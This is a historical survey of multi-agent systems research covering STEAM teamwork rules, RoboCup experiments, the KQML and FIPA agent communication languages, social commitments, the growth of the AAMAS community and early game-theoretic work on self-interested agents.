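- A pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle without telling anyone, so the company planned a needless detour around it.
- A whole company ran out of ammunition and failed to conclude that the mission was over.

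The programmers first tried adding an instruction for each failure, but they could do so only after seeing the failure happen. Tambe then gave the pilots STEAM, a general model of teamwork with 283 rules that do not mention helicopters.

In STEAM, the leader broadcasts a request before a team activity, and the team begins only when every member has confirmed. If a pilot learns something that ends the activity, it tells the team before acting on it. STEAM also records which jobs an activity depends on. If scouting is essential and the scout crashes, the others can infer that the activity has failed and look for a replacement. If there is none, they go home. Tambe based STEAM on joint intentions, but he arranged them in a hierarchy of steps and subteams resembling a partial SharedPlan.

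Announcing the start and end of everything takes a lot of messages, and in hostile territory a message can be dangerous. A STEAM pilot therefore sends one only if it is worth the cost. Let τ be the probability that the others don't already know a fact, M the penalty if the team miscoordinates as a result, and C the cost of a message. If B is the benefit of ending the activity smoothly, silence is worth B − τM on average and speaking is worth B − C, assuming that messages arrive. Speaking is better when

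τM > C.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that sending a message carries a penalty of 2 and there is a 10% chance that the others have missed something. If missing an enemy tank carries a penalty of 50, the expected penalty for staying silent is 0.1 × 50 = 5, so the pilot reports the tank. If missing a routine waypoint carries a penalty of 5, the expected penalty is only 0.5, so the pilot says nothing. In fog, the chance that they have missed the waypoint might rise to 60%, which raises the expected penalty to 3, and the pilot now reports the waypoint too. STEAM itself used only rough values of low, medium and high, and the programmers had to supply the penalties.

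Tambe compared selective teams, which followed this rule, with cautious teams, which always communicated, and reckless teams, which communicated very little. The cautious teams completed their missions but sent 10 to 20 times as many messages, and with more than six pilots their simulation could no longer run in real time. The reckless helicopter company got stuck on the way to the battle. In a second setting, where escorts protected transport helicopters, a reckless team succeeded with only one or two messages, which suggests that even the selective teams sometimes sent more than they needed. When Tambe made the transports arrive late, the reckless team failed but the selective team still succeeded.

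STEAM dealt with all of the failures Tambe had listed, if going home when nothing better was possible counts as dealing with them for the company. The transport pilots reused all 283 rules unchanged. The teams took part in about ten large exercises, and the expert pilots who set the missions judged the teams favourably. Tambe estimated that reproducing STEAM's selective communication alone would have taken hundreds of special instructions, but nobody tested the estimate by writing them.

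### A test in simulated soccer

At RoboCup, an international soccer tournament for robots and software agents, the group competed against teams that other researchers had built. In the simulation league, eleven separate programs control the players on each team. Each player sees only part of the field and may not notice an approaching ball.

Tambe, Adibi and colleagues report in *ISIS* that their team came third of more than 30 in the league at the first tournament, in Nagoya in August 1997. A new version came fourth in 1998. A ranking does not show how much teamwork contributed, since a team may win because its players shoot well. For *Two Fielded Teams and Two Experts*, Tambe, Kaminka and colleagues therefore played each version against two rival teams, with STEAM's messages on and then off. They turned the messages off by setting their cost so high that no player ever sent one. The table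 gives the average goal difference per game.

| Team and opponent | Messages on | Messages off |
|---|---|---|
| **1997 team against Andhill97** | −3.38 | −4.36 |
| **1997 team against CMUnited97** | 3.27 | 1.73 |
| **1998 team against Andhill97** | −1.53 | −2.13 |
| **1998 team against CMUnited97** | 4.04 | 3.91 |

Messages helped the 1997 team by about one goal a game against Andhill97 and one and a half against CMUnited97, both statistically significant differences. They made no significant difference to the 1998 team against either opponent. Tambe and colleagues attribute this to how precisely the players could locate themselves and the ball. The 1997 players knew these positions only roughly, so they relied on a teammate who stayed in a known place, such as the goal, to tell them when the ball was far away. The 1998 players calculated exact positions and noticed this on their own.

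That explanation fits the rule for sending messages, since a message is of little use if everyone already knows its content. But it is an after-the-fact interpretation. The experiment did not isolate the effect of knowing exact positions, because the two teams also differed in other ways, such as whether players' zones overlapped.

### Unreliable channels and the cost of reasoning

Joint intentions depend on mutual belief, which can be impossible to reach with certainty if messages may get lost. In the standard illustration, two generals must attack together but can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. One proposes attacking at dawn and the other confirms, but the second general can't tell whether the confirmation arrived, and a reply to it would raise the same doubt. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses gave a general proof that no number of confirmations is enough to reach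 certainty.

Levesque and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that agents can always reach the mutual belief they need. They also suggested using the reason q to let agents drop a commitment, for example by giving it an expiry date. Ana and Ben could agree to stop at six o'clock whatever happens. If their clocks agree, neither has to send a message at six. This limits how long an agent can remain stuck, but it doesn't let Ana tell Ben at five that she is lost. In STEAM, the leader repeats a request if it hears no answer in time. This makes up for many ordinary message losses, but it can't provide certainty, and Tambe left the general problem for future work.

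Agents also cannot run the theories directly, because mutual belief involves an endless series of beliefs about beliefs, which no program can list. Tambe answered that researchers meant the theories as specifications for designers, not as formulas for agents to use in proving theorems. Each STEAM agent keeps one list of facts it assumes the whole team shares, and changes it only as part of a team activity. This makes the reasoning manageable, but two agents' lists can differ if a message fails to arrive.

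STEAM is also simpler in that its members do not bargain. If they disagree about what to do next, the subordinates follow the leader. That suits pilots in one company much better than agents with different principals. The pilots shared the same rules and message format, so they were not working with unfamiliar partners. Tambe noted that they might need a generic communication language to talk to agents built without STEAM.

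## Languages for agents to talk in, 1990 to 2005

Tambe's simulated helicopter pilots could exchange messages because one group had programmed them all, but programs from different organisations had no common message format. In the 1990s researchers tried to give them an agent communication language, a standard set of message types, such as inform and request, with defined meanings. They hoped this would let any agent request a fact, a service or a price from any other, whoever had built them.

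### Speech acts

The message types came from the philosophy of language. In the 1950s the philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that people often speak to do something rather than to describe something. When a registrar pronounces a couple married, their legal status changes, and saying "I promise to pay" makes a promise. John Searle developed this into a general theory of speech acts in 1969. On this view, "The door is shut", "Shut the door" and "I will shut the door" all concern the door being shut, but the first is a statement, the second a request and the third a promise.

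AI researchers liked speech act theory because it let a program plan what to say the same way it planned what to do. Traum describes speech acts as actions that change the world, mostly by changing the mental states of the participants in the conversation. An agent that needs a door shut can therefore compare shutting it with asking someone else to. Cohen and Levesque, in *Performatives in a Rationally Based Speech Act Theory*, tested their logic of intention on sentences that name their own speech act. They wanted it to explain why "I request you" is a request, while "I lie to you that p" defeats itself.

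### KQML

Around 1990, the US defence research agency DARPA backed the Knowledge Sharing Effort, a group of university and company researchers who wanted to build large stores of knowledge that other people's programs could reuse. The group developed KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, so that those programs could ask for the knowledge. Finin, Weber and colleagues (1993) described the language in a draft, *Specification of the KQML Agent-Communication Language*.

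KQML separates the type of a message from its content. According to *The KQML Language*, a page of its documentation, an agent writes the content in any language and wraps it in a KQML message. The wrapper names the sender, the receiver and the type of message, called a performative. It can also name the language of the content and an ontology, or agreed vocabulary. If agent A sends B a "tell" message with the content "raining", B can recognise it as a statement even if it can't interpret "raining".

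The designers at first defined the performatives only in English. *Basic informative performatives*, a list of such definitions, explains that "tell" indicates that a sentence is in the sender's virtual knowledge base. The knowledge base is virtual because the agent need not store its information as a list of sentences. "Achieve" is defined less clearly, as a request that the recipient try to make a sentence true or, "technically", as the sender wanting the recipient to want to make it true. These differ, because a sender can want something without asking for it, and a recipient can want something without trying to bring it about. Two programmers could therefore follow the same definition and build agents that react differently to the same message.

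Cohen and Levesque objected in 1995 that KQML's English definitions were vague and ambiguous. They also noticed that it had no performative for making a promise. *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (Wooldridge, 1999) cites their argument that many multi-agent systems need promises to coordinate.

Yannis Labrou and Tim Finin worked on a formal definition of KQML, but by then the language had split into dialects. Some programmers sent nearly every message as a variant of "tell" and hardly used the other performatives.

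### FIPA's standard

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, or FIPA, was a non-profit association in Geneva that wrote standards for agents from 1996. It had 56 member companies and universities by June 2002. FIPA took most of its language from Arcol, which France Télécom had developed. *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals*, which submitted Arcol to FIPA, recommended the technology partly because it rested on a well-defined theory of communication and cooperation.

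FIPA (2002) defines thirteen fields for a message, of which only the performative is compulsory. The message below uses all but one. It adapts an example in which one agent asks another for an offer on fifty boxes of plums. In this version, Ana makes jam, Ben sells fruit, and each has an agent to trade for them.

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| performative | cfp | Type of message, here a call for proposals |
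| sender | ana-buyer | Agent sending the message |
| receiver | ben-seller | Agent that should read it |
| reply-to | ana-buyer | Agent that should get the answer |
| content | ((action ben-seller (sell plum 50)) (any ?x (and (= (price plum) ?x) (< ?x 10)))) | "At what price below 10 will you sell 50 boxes of plums?" |
| language | fipa-sl | Formal language of the content |
| encoding | US-ASCII | Character code of the content |
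| ontology | fruit-market | Vocabulary that gives "plum" and "price" their meaning |
| protocol | fipa-contract-net | Sequence of messages that the agents will follow |
| conversation-id | ana-buyer-27 | Label for the whole conversation |
| reply-with | cfp-1 | Label for the answer to quote |
| in-reply-to | (empty) | Label of an earlier message, needed only in an answer |
| reply-by | 5 March, 12:00 | Deadline for the answer |

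FIPA also published a library of 22 performatives. The only one an agent must support is "not-understood", which it sends when it cannot process a message. The others are optional, but an agent that supports them must use them as the library defines them.

FIPA (2002) defines each performative in a logic of beliefs and intentions. If agent i informs agent j of a proposition φ, the definition is:

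- Precondition: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)
- Intended effect: Bⱼφ

Bᵢφ means that i believes φ. Bifⱼφ means that j either believes φ or believes that it is false. Uifⱼφ means that j is unsure about φ but leans one way or the other. ∧, ∨ and ¬ stand for "and", "or" and "not". In words, i must believe φ and must not believe that j already has an opinion about it, and the message is meant to get j to believe φ too.

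Suppose φ is the proposition that Ben's plums are in stock. Ben's agent may use "inform" to tell Ana's agent φ if it believes φ and does not think Ana's agent has a view on it. If it thinks Ana's agent is unsure but leans towards believing φ, it should use "confirm" instead. A sender uses "disconfirm" to correct a false belief, such as that sharks are mammals. In each case, the receiver is entitled to conclude that the sender believes what it said, but whether the receiver adopts that belief depends on how much it trusts the sender.

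The precondition turns the old assumption of benevolence into a rule of the language, because an agent that informs another of something it does not believe is misusing the word "inform". The rule made sense for Arcol, which France Télécom had designed for programs that each served a single human user, but it is awkward for trade. FIPA notes in a footnote that an agent might have reasons not to be sincere, such as protecting confidential information, and leaves such cases out of the standard. In another note, it concedes that a negotiator may bid one price while prepared to accept another.

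FIPA's language also still lacked promises. FIPA defines agreeing to do something as informing the other agent of an intention. If Ben's agent agrees to deliver plums and later drops the intention, its original message was still correct, because it had the intention when it sent the message.

### Protocols and JADE

An agent that relied on these definitions alone would have to reason about another agent's beliefs before every message. FIPA warned developers that this was "an extremely ambitious undertaking" and advised them to use interaction protocols, which are fixed patterns of messages that define each agent's possible replies at each step.

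FIPA's Contract Net protocol updates Smith's method for handing out jobs. Ana's agent sends its call for proposals to several sellers. Each seller replies before the deadline with "propose" and a price, or with "refuse". Ana's agent sends "accept-proposal" to the seller it chooses and "reject-proposal" to the others. The chosen seller later sends "inform" to report that it has done the job, or "failure" with a reason. FIPA added the explicit rejections, which let losing bidders stop waiting. Every reply carries the conversation's label, so an agent can bargain with ten sellers at once without mixing up their answers.

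A simple program can follow these steps by looking up which messages may come next, without any theory of what the sellers believe. Many programmers worked this way with JADE, a free platform that Telecom Italia developed with the University of Parma. JADE gave Java programmers ready-made code for sending FIPA messages, finding other agents and running the standard protocols.

JADE did not explicitly handle the formal meanings of messages. *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide* presents an extension that does. The extension can, for instance, reject an "inform" message whose content is an action instead of a proposition. Without it, JADE would deliver an "inform" message with any content.

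### Why nobody could check the meanings

In 1998, Munindar Singh of North Carolina State University and Michael Wooldridge in London separately made what became the central objection to FIPA's approach. They argued that a standard is of little use unless people can tell who is following it, and that FIPA's definitions depend on the sender's private beliefs, which others cannot check.

Suppose Ben's agent informs Ana's that the plums were picked yesterday, and they turn out to be a week old. The agent may still have followed the standard, because a supplier may have misled it into believing what it said. It could also have broken the standard by telling the truth, if the plums were fresh but it believed they were old. Ana cannot tell whether the agent followed the standard by inspecting the plums and the messages, because neither shows what the agent believed.

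Reading an agent's program would not necessarily show what the agent believes. Singh considered the rule that an agent believes it is raining only if it has a list called "beliefs" with "raining" on it. Most useful programs have no such list. Two programs with identical lists might also behave so differently, because of the rest of their code, that it would be hard to say they believed the same things. Without the rule, people can claim whatever they like about what a program believes. An agent then complies whenever its designer says it does, even if only in a code comment stating that the program is correct.

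This matters less when one team builds all the agents and can test them together. In an open system, such as a market that any company's agent can join, traders need to know which agent is at fault when a deal goes wrong.

Wooldridge tried to make a definition based on the sender's state possible to check. He replaced belief with a notion of knowledge from the theory of distributed computing. A program knows φ if φ is true in every situation where its memory and its place in the code are the same as they are now. Suppose Ben's program sends "plums in stock" only when its stock counter is above zero, and the counter always matches the warehouse. Then whenever the program sends the message, it knows that plums are in stock. One can prove this from the code, even if nothing in the code is called a belief.

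Wooldridge offered his language as a proof of concept, not as a rival standard. It included two kinds of promise, one to do something before a condition becomes true and one not to do something until then. Huget and Wooldridge (2004) later automated this sort of check using model checking, in which a computer systematically examines the states a program can reach. This approach addresses the complaint that nobody knows how to find beliefs in code, but it doesn't help Ana much, because she would need Ben's code or an accurate model of it, and Ben may want to keep his pricing methods secret.

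### Public commitments

Singh wanted to base meaning on public conventions instead. He gave the example of an auction, where a person who bids for an expensive item owes the price even if they didn't intend to pay. He argued that the rules of the agents' society should likewise determine what a message counts as, regardless of what the sender was thinking.

The basic unit of his approach is the social commitment, an obligation that one agent owes another. It differs from the commitments in Cohen and Levesque's logic, which are goals inside an agent. In the notation of later work, C(x, y, p, q) means that x is committed to y to bring about q if p happens. Messages create commitments, and an agent discharges a commitment by doing what it promised. Further rules determine when and how an agent can cancel one.

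In an invented example, Ben's agent quotes 8 a box for fifty boxes of plums, or 400 in total.

| Event | Ben's agent is committed to | Ana's agent is committed to |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's agent makes an offer that is open until noon | Deliver by Friday, if Ana's agent accepts by noon | Nothing |
| Ana's agent accepts at 11 | Deliver by Friday | Pay 400 within a week of delivery |
| The plums arrive on Thursday | Nothing, having discharged its commitment | Pay 400 by the following Thursday |
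| Ana's agent pays on Monday | Nothing | Nothing, having discharged its commitment |

Anyone with a record of these events can work out who owes what at each stage. If Friday passes without a delivery, Ben's agent has broken its commitment, whatever it believed or intended, and Ana can tell this without seeing its code.

If frost ruins the plums on Wednesday, Ben's agent might try to cancel. Singh allowed this but proposed higher-level commitments, which he called metacommitments, to prevent agents from cancelling freely. For example, the market's rules might let a seller such as Ben's agent cancel if it tells the buyer at once and pays 40 in compensation.

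Commitments also allow more variety than a fixed sequence of messages. If Ana's agent pays before the delivery, a strict protocol might treat the payment as an error, but with commitments it discharges the commitment early. Singh gave another example, in which an agent ends a negotiation by repeating the agreed price. Commitments allow this, but Arcol did not, because the sender believes the other agent already knows the price. FIPA's precondition for "inform" rules it out for the same reason.

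### What commitments leave unsolved

The record has to be complete, and both sides have to agree on it. Delivery is a physical event, and Ana may say that the plums never came or that they arrived rotten. Messages can also get lost, leaving the two sides with different accounts of what they owe. Some rules are hard to check even when every message arrives. In one of Singh's examples, a seller must quote the same price to every buyer within a certain period. Each buyer sees only its own quote, so someone would have to compare all the quotes to check that the seller complied.

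Deadlines are important too. If Ben's agent promises to deliver but gives no date, nobody can ever point to a moment when it has broken the promise.

Singh accepted that private states could not disappear altogether. If a society's rules require agents to be sincere, those rules must also give a way to judge what an agent believes. He worried that definitions based purely on behaviour might limit how well people could describe complicated agents, and he was working on combining commitments with publicly defined mental states. His approach also left each society to publish its own rules, so agents from different societies would understand each other only as far as those rules agreed.

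Finally, finding that an agent has broken a commitment does not give it a reason to keep the next one. A selfish seller will deliver the plums only if it gains more by doing so than by keeping them, which may depend on fines, its reputation or the prospect of future trade. Commitments make such penalties easier to apply because they show who is at fault, but somebody still has to design and impose the penalties.

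### What developers adopted

Developers took up the message formats and protocols more readily than the formal meanings. FIPA's specifications became standards in December 2002, and according to *FIPA-ACL Specifications*, an unsigned summary, the organisation became part of the IEEE Computer Society in 2005. A set of KQML's message types also survived in Jason, a platform for programming agents with beliefs and plans.

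The larger hope that agents from different makers would talk freely did not come true in the 1990s. Singh reported in 1998 that agents from different vendors, or even different research projects, could not communicate. He blamed the emphasis on private mental states, which let each designer interpret messages in their own way. Labrou, Finin and Peng gave a more practical reason in *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages*. They thought the argument over formal meaning had crowded out problems that developers needed to solve before they could build robust systems, such as directories and other services, links to the web and rules for conversations.

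These explanations can both be true, but neither comes from a survey of companies that decided against agent languages. The problem of meaning was still hard in 2007, when Vieira, Moreira and colleagues wrote in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication in an Agent-Oriented Programming Language* that giving speech-act languages a satisfactory formal meaning was extremely difficult. They defined communication for one programming language, AgentSpeak, in which an agent's beliefs are explicit data. This makes the effect of a message precise, but only for agents written in AgentSpeak.

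Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, put some of the blame on their own research community, which they say failed to communicate its work and build on it. They believe the formal distinctions are still useful now that many agents write to one another in ordinary language. In their example, someone who hopes to avoid a visitor has their agent ask the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. The host's agent should answer only if it can look up the time. If it asks the visitor and explains who wants to know, the result could be embarrassing. A formal language can have one message type for "tell me if you know" and another for "find out for me", whereas a question in plain English may leave the other agent to guess which is meant.

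## How the research community formed and what it built, 1980 to 2021

The research community for distributed problem solving, teamwork and agent languages began with the 1980 workshop on distributed AI and gained a single main conference in 2002.

### From workshops to a joint conference

North American researchers continued to hold distributed AI workshops after 1980. European researchers started a series called Modelling Autonomous Agents in a Multi-Agent World (MAAMAW), which first met in Cambridge in 1989, and Japan had a community called Multi-Agent and Cooperative Computing. The three groups jointly organised the First International Conference on Multiagent Systems (ICMAS) in San Francisco from June 12 to 14, 1995. Victor Lesser chaired it. AAAI's proceedings page, *First International Conference on Multiagent Systems*, attributes the conference to a growing recognition that multi-agent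 systems mattered for computer science and for commercial network applications.

The call for papers for the International Conference on Multi-Agent Systems (ICMAS), *CFP* (Finin, 1994), covered a wider subject than Davis's 1980 definition of distributed AI, which had given the whole network one task. The call included agents with either common or distinct goals, and the organisers invited papers on negotiation in both cooperative and competitive situations. Distributed AI was one of twenty suggested topics. According to dblp, a computer science bibliography, ICMAS met again in Kyoto in 1996, in Paris in 1998, and in 2000.

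Two other series started in the same decade. The workshop on Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages (ATAL) focused on the logics and designs of individual agents. dblp's *International Joint Conference on Autonomous Agents & Multiagent Systems (AAMAS)* lists eight ATAL workshops, one a year from Amsterdam in 1994 to Seattle in 2001.

The International Conference on Autonomous Agents first met in February 1997 in Marina del Rey, California, and focused on working systems. Johnson and Hayes-Roth (1998), who report on it in *The First Autonomous Agents Conference*, thought theorists already had enough places to publish in ATAL, MAAMAW and the distributed AI workshops. They wanted people who built robots, web assistants, expert advisers and animated characters to learn from each other, because they all had trouble making agents behave sensibly in unpredictable surroundings. Twenty-nine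 groups demonstrated software. Danny Hillis of Disney explained that the crowd scenes in *The Hunchback of Notre Dame* used autonomous agents as extras, each with a small repertoire of behaviours.

Another speaker presented Guardian, an agent that Hayes-Roth had helped develop to monitor patients after heart surgery. In a test with patients from a commercial training simulator, eight out of ten intensive-care doctors and nurses made serious errors, while Guardian gave the right diagnosis and treatment in all of its 100 trials. Guardian still needed certification before anyone could test it in a real hospital.

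About fifty members of the press came to the conference. Johnson and Hayes-Roth wondered whether agents would suffer from exaggerated expectations, as AI had in the 1980s, but were optimistic because computer games and internet shopping services had begun to use agents.

### AAMAS and the organisations around it

In July 2002 the three series met together in Bologna as the International Joint Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems, or AAMAS. AAMAS's *Past Events* lists it as the sixth Autonomous Agents conference, the fifth ICMAS and the ninth ATAL. APICe's announcement, *AAMAS 2002*, described agents as both a promising technology and "a new way of thinking". In *Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems* (Endriss, Nowé and colleagues, 2021), Maria Gini of the University of Minnesota recalled that the conference took place in a medieval palace with poor acoustics, and that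 one speaker lectured from California over an unreliable internet connection. She still believed the merger was right because it kept the field from splitting into too many small conferences.

AAMAS belongs to the non-profit International Foundation for Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (IFAAMAS), which has published the proceedings since 2007. The field's journal, *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, is slightly older than the joint conference. Katia Sycara edited its first volume in 1998. The journal's partnership with IFAAMAS now lets researchers present their recent journal articles at AAMAS.

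In Europe, the European Commission paid for a series of projects called AgentLink, which supported research and tried to interest companies in it. The third project drew on about 200 companies and academic organisations, according to IST Results, a news service on European research. AgentLink published roadmaps for the field in 2003 and 2005. The second named six areas that needed work:

- software reliable enough for industry
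- agreed standards
- infrastructure for open communities of agents
- reasoning in open environments
- learning
- trust and reputation

### Submissions and attendance

The table gives the number of submissions to five conferences. The 2002 and 2007 figures come from an unofficial tally, and the 2017 figures come from CORE's *Data Comparator 66*, part of a ranking of computer science conferences. The 2026 figure, from IFAAMAS's *Welcome Message from the Chairs* (2026), counts only the papers that reviewers assessed, after the chairs had rejected some for breaking the rules.

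| Conference | Papers submitted | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Autonomous Agents 1997** | 168 | 59 | 35% |
| **AAMAS 2002** | 530 | 142 | 27% |
| **AAMAS 2007** | 531 | 121 | 23% |
| **AAMAS 2017** | 567 | 155 | 27% |
| **AAMAS 2026** | 1,359 | 338 | 25% |

There were only slightly more submissions in 2017 than in 2002. By 2026 the number had more than doubled, and according to AAMAS (2026) it was about 50% above the previous record.

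Attendance is harder to compare. The unofficial tally lists about 700 people for Bologna and 515 for Honolulu in 2007. More than 1,000 people registered for the online conference in 2021. The 2026 conference in Paphos, Cyprus, had more than 950 participants from 45 countries. Its organisers called this a record, which is true only if one leaves out the 2021 conference.

The 2026 submissions also show what the community now works on. By IFAAMAS's approximate count, learning received 385 papers, game theory and economics 285, a new area for generative and agentic AI 191, and the engineering of multi-agent systems 110.

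### Agents as a way to write software

Many of these researchers hoped that programmers in general would one day build software out of agents. In the early 1990s Yoav Shoham of Stanford University proposed agent-oriented programming, which he presented as a special case of object-oriented programming. An object is a piece of a program that holds data and responds to messages from other pieces. The programmer decides what the data and messages are. In Shoham's version, the data are an agent's beliefs, abilities and commitments, and the messages are speech acts such as informing and requesting.

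Shoham tried the idea out in a small language called AGENT-0. A programmer controls an AGENT-0 agent mainly by writing commitment rules, which determine when it takes on an obligation. One such rule, put into English, is:

- If another agent asks me to do something at a certain time,
- and I believe that this agent is a friend, that I can do what it asks, and that I have no other commitment at that time,
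- then I commit myself to that agent to do it.

Suppose Ben's agent has this rule and believes that Ana's agent is a friend. On Friday, Ana's agent asks it to send a sales report at nine on Monday. All the conditions hold, so Ben's agent adds the commitment to its list. If another friend then asks it to do something else at nine on Monday, the rule doesn't apply, because that time is taken. A request from a stranger has no effect either. The agent repeatedly reads its messages, updates its beliefs and commitments, and carries out whatever is due. At nine on Monday it sends the report, unless Ana's agent has withdrawn the request.

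The rule lets the programmer decide how helpful the agent is. Without the condition about friends, Ben's agent would help anyone when it was free, much like a node in the Contract Net. But AGENT-0's agents believed whatever other agents told them. They also couldn't plan. An agent could commit to sending a report, but it couldn't accept a goal such as raising sales and work out the steps.

Nick Jennings, who had built the GRATE system for electricity networks, made a broader case for agents around 2000. He observed that large software systems consist of subsystems, and that most interactions occur within subsystems rather than between them. Interactions between subsystems cause much of the difficulty because designers cannot foresee them all. Jennings proposed making each subsystem an agent that decides for itself, while the program is running, which other agents to deal with and how.

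In an online shop, for example, a conventional ordering program might call a courier's booking program and fail if that courier is on strike. An ordering agent could request offers from several couriers' agents and choose among the offers it receives. The couriers' agents could also refuse, whereas an object normally runs any method that another part of the program calls. *Software Development with Objects, Agents* makes a similar argument for electronic commerce and digital libraries, where different organisations design and run the parts.

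Jennings acknowledged that if agents choose their interactions as they go, their designer can't fully predict those interactions or how the whole system will behave. He also admitted that nobody had measurements showing that agents produced better software than other methods, so his case rested on reasoning alone. He still expected agents to become a mainstream way of building software.

### The dispute over impact

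In 2007, James Hendler complained in *Where Are All the Intelligent Agents?* that there had been much research and talk about agents but few real-world implementations. Hendler edited *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, the magazine that published the essay, and had managed research programmes on agents at DARPA. Several readers replied in the next issue. In *The Agents Are All Busy Doing Stuff!* (2007), Peter McBurney and Michael Luck answered that agent technologies were everywhere. Luck later explained that companies had not labelled or promoted them as agent technologies.

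Luck gave two reasons for this in Endriss and colleagues' article. The first was that AI had a poor reputation for many years, so the label would have put buyers off, whereas calling products "object-oriented" had helped to sell them. Even researchers often avoided the words "agents" and "artificial intelligence" when AAMAS began. The second was that some users of agents, such as firms with automated trading systems, kept quiet to protect a commercial advantage.

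This is plausible but hard to check, because outsiders can't distinguish a company that keeps its agents secret from one that has none. The answer also depends on what counts as an agent. Disney's film extras qualify if an agent only has to perceive its surroundings and act on its own, but not if it must reason about beliefs and goals or negotiate with agents from other companies. Luck had already discussed the difficulty of defining agents in *From definition to deployment*.

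Luck also agreed with part of the complaint. He was one of five contributors to *Impact for Agents* (Wagner, Gasser and colleagues), which accepted that commercial applications had not grown in step with research. This is consistent with his reply to Hendler, since companies could be using some of the field's techniques without buying the platforms and languages its researchers had built for them.

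Dignum and Dignum (2020) took a much gloomier view in *Agents are Dead. Long live Agents!*, after more than 25 years in the field. They wrote that agents had failed to deliver in electronic commerce, web services, educational games and social simulation. The first cause they gave was the lack of a platform that people outside the community could readily use. Anyone could download deep-learning software and soon apply it to a problem. JADE was also free, but it mainly handled messages and left programmers to write the agents' reasoning. Languages that included beliefs and goals often led to convoluted programs, because many everyday actions are easier to write as a plain list of steps.

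Second, the theories left out what applications needed. Video game characters, for example, seemed an ideal use for agents with goals, but they also have to move their bodies, which no standard agent platform supported. Researchers offered little guidance on how to connect slow deliberation over goals to fast control of movement.

Dignum and Dignum were also disappointed by work on open systems, which agents from different makers can join. In most cases, programmers still wrote all the agents from scratch to fit one system. Research on agents that decide for themselves whether and how to join an existing system had produced only small demonstrations.

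### The panel of 2021

The twentieth AAMAS included a panel on the field's history, and Endriss and colleagues published written contributions from five panellists. Gini agreed that the community's designs for agents and multi-agent systems had led to few systems in real use. She suggested the task might have been too difficult, and recommended studying how complex systems behave as a whole instead of building more tools.

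Luck and Jaime Sichman of the University of São Paulo pointed to a more visible success, the simulations that researchers used to study the spread of COVID-19. These simulations contain many artificial people who follow rules about things such as travel and contact, and they show how an epidemic might develop from that behaviour. This is good evidence that simulating agents is useful, but weaker evidence for the software Jennings had in mind because, as Dignum and Dignum note, the people who simulate societies and the people who build agents to solve practical problems form two nearly independent communities.

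Lesser worried about divisions of this kind within AAMAS itself. He valued its range of subjects, but doubted whether researchers in one area knew the main questions and results in the others. He warned that the field could break up into smaller conferences if nobody dealt with this. Dignum and Dignum had gone further, writing that research combining the three original areas had never really taken off.

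Lesser's technical criticism went back to his early research. In 1981, Davis and Smith had expected machines to produce data ever faster than they could send it. Forty years later, Lesser judged that the balance between producing and sending data had not changed much, so many applications still needed agents that worked with partial information. The field lacked a quantitative theory that could explain and predict how well a system of such agents would perform, and he saw only limited progress toward one since the beginning.

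He did credit the field with good mathematical frameworks for stating coordination problems, such as distributed constraint optimisation. Suppose twenty wireless routers in a block of flats must each choose one of five channels, and every pair of neighbouring routers on the same channel adds 1 to a total penalty. The routers exchange messages with their neighbours to search for the combination with the lowest penalty. Trying all 5²⁰ combinations, about 95 trillion, is impractical. The framework lets researchers work out how hard such problems are and design methods that find the best answer or come close.

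The other framework Lesser named is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It describes agents that act over time in a changing environment. Each agent sees only part of the situation, and all try to maximise one shared reward.

Lesser warned against mistaking these frameworks for the missing theory. An engineer can use the first to look for a good choice of channels, but may still not know how much worse the network would perform with forty more routers or if a tenth of its messages were lost.

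Both frameworks also give the agents a single total to improve. If the routers belong to different households, the combination with the best total for the building may leave one household with a worse connection than before, and neither framework includes a reason for that household to accept the change.

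## Self-interested agents: bargaining, markets and game theory, 1985 to 2010

In the mid-1980s, most researchers in distributed AI were building agents that helped whenever asked. In *Deals Among Rational Agents* (1985), Rosenschein and Genesereth, two computer scientists at Stanford University, asked what agents would do if their owners wanted different things. They observed that virtually everyone in the field had given agents identical or non-conflicting goals. They called this the benevolent agent assumption and did not make it in their paper.

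They imagined military vehicles from two allied countries meeting on different missions, and automated secretaries arranging meetings for owners who preferred different times. Such agents have mixed motives. Even enemy vehicles might both benefit from avoiding a fight for a while.

### Binding deals

In Rosenschein and Genesereth's model, each agent chooses a move and, at the same time, lists the joint outcomes it would accept. If exactly one outcome is on every list, it becomes the deal, and the agents must carry out their parts. If several are, an arbiter picks one. If none is, each agent makes the move it chose.

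Suppose Ana's and Ben's scheduling assistants play the Prisoner's Dilemma this way. Each lists mutual honesty and its favourite outcome, in which it alone cheats. Only mutual honesty is on both lists, so both have to be honest and each gets 1 instead of 0, which an ordinary promise would not have been enough to achieve.

Rosenschein and Genesereth also proved that a rational agent can leave out of its offer any outcome that is worse for everyone than some other outcome, provided that the other agents' offers are rational and do not depend on its own. So neither assistant needs to offer mutual cheating. They may still fail to agree, because their offers do not overlap if each assistant names only its favourite outcome. The model also assumes that somebody can force agents to keep their agreements.

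### What changes when agents have different owners

When agents belong to different companies, no one can program them all for the good of the whole system. *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) gives the example of rival telephone companies whose computers share message traffic. The companies can agree on rules for these exchanges, but each will program its computer in its own interest. Mechanism design means choosing rules under which self-interested agents produce a desired result.

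In 1994, some researchers still used "multi-agent systems" only for work on self-interested agents. Durfee and Rosenschein tried to distinguish this work from distributed problem solving. They considered defining the older field by its agents' common goals, but found no clear boundary. Negotiators for a union and an employer, for instance, both want a contract but disagree about its terms. They also suggested that the two fields could fit together, with multi-agent systems research finding incentives for agents to be honest and helpful, and distributed problem solving using such agents to solve problems.

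Their third suggestion was to look at what researchers hold fixed and what they vary.

| | Agents | Surroundings | Desired result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Distributed problem solving** | Fixed | Vary | Good performance, such as a quick and correct answer |
| **Multi-agent systems** | Vary | Fixed | Good conduct among the agents, such as honesty |

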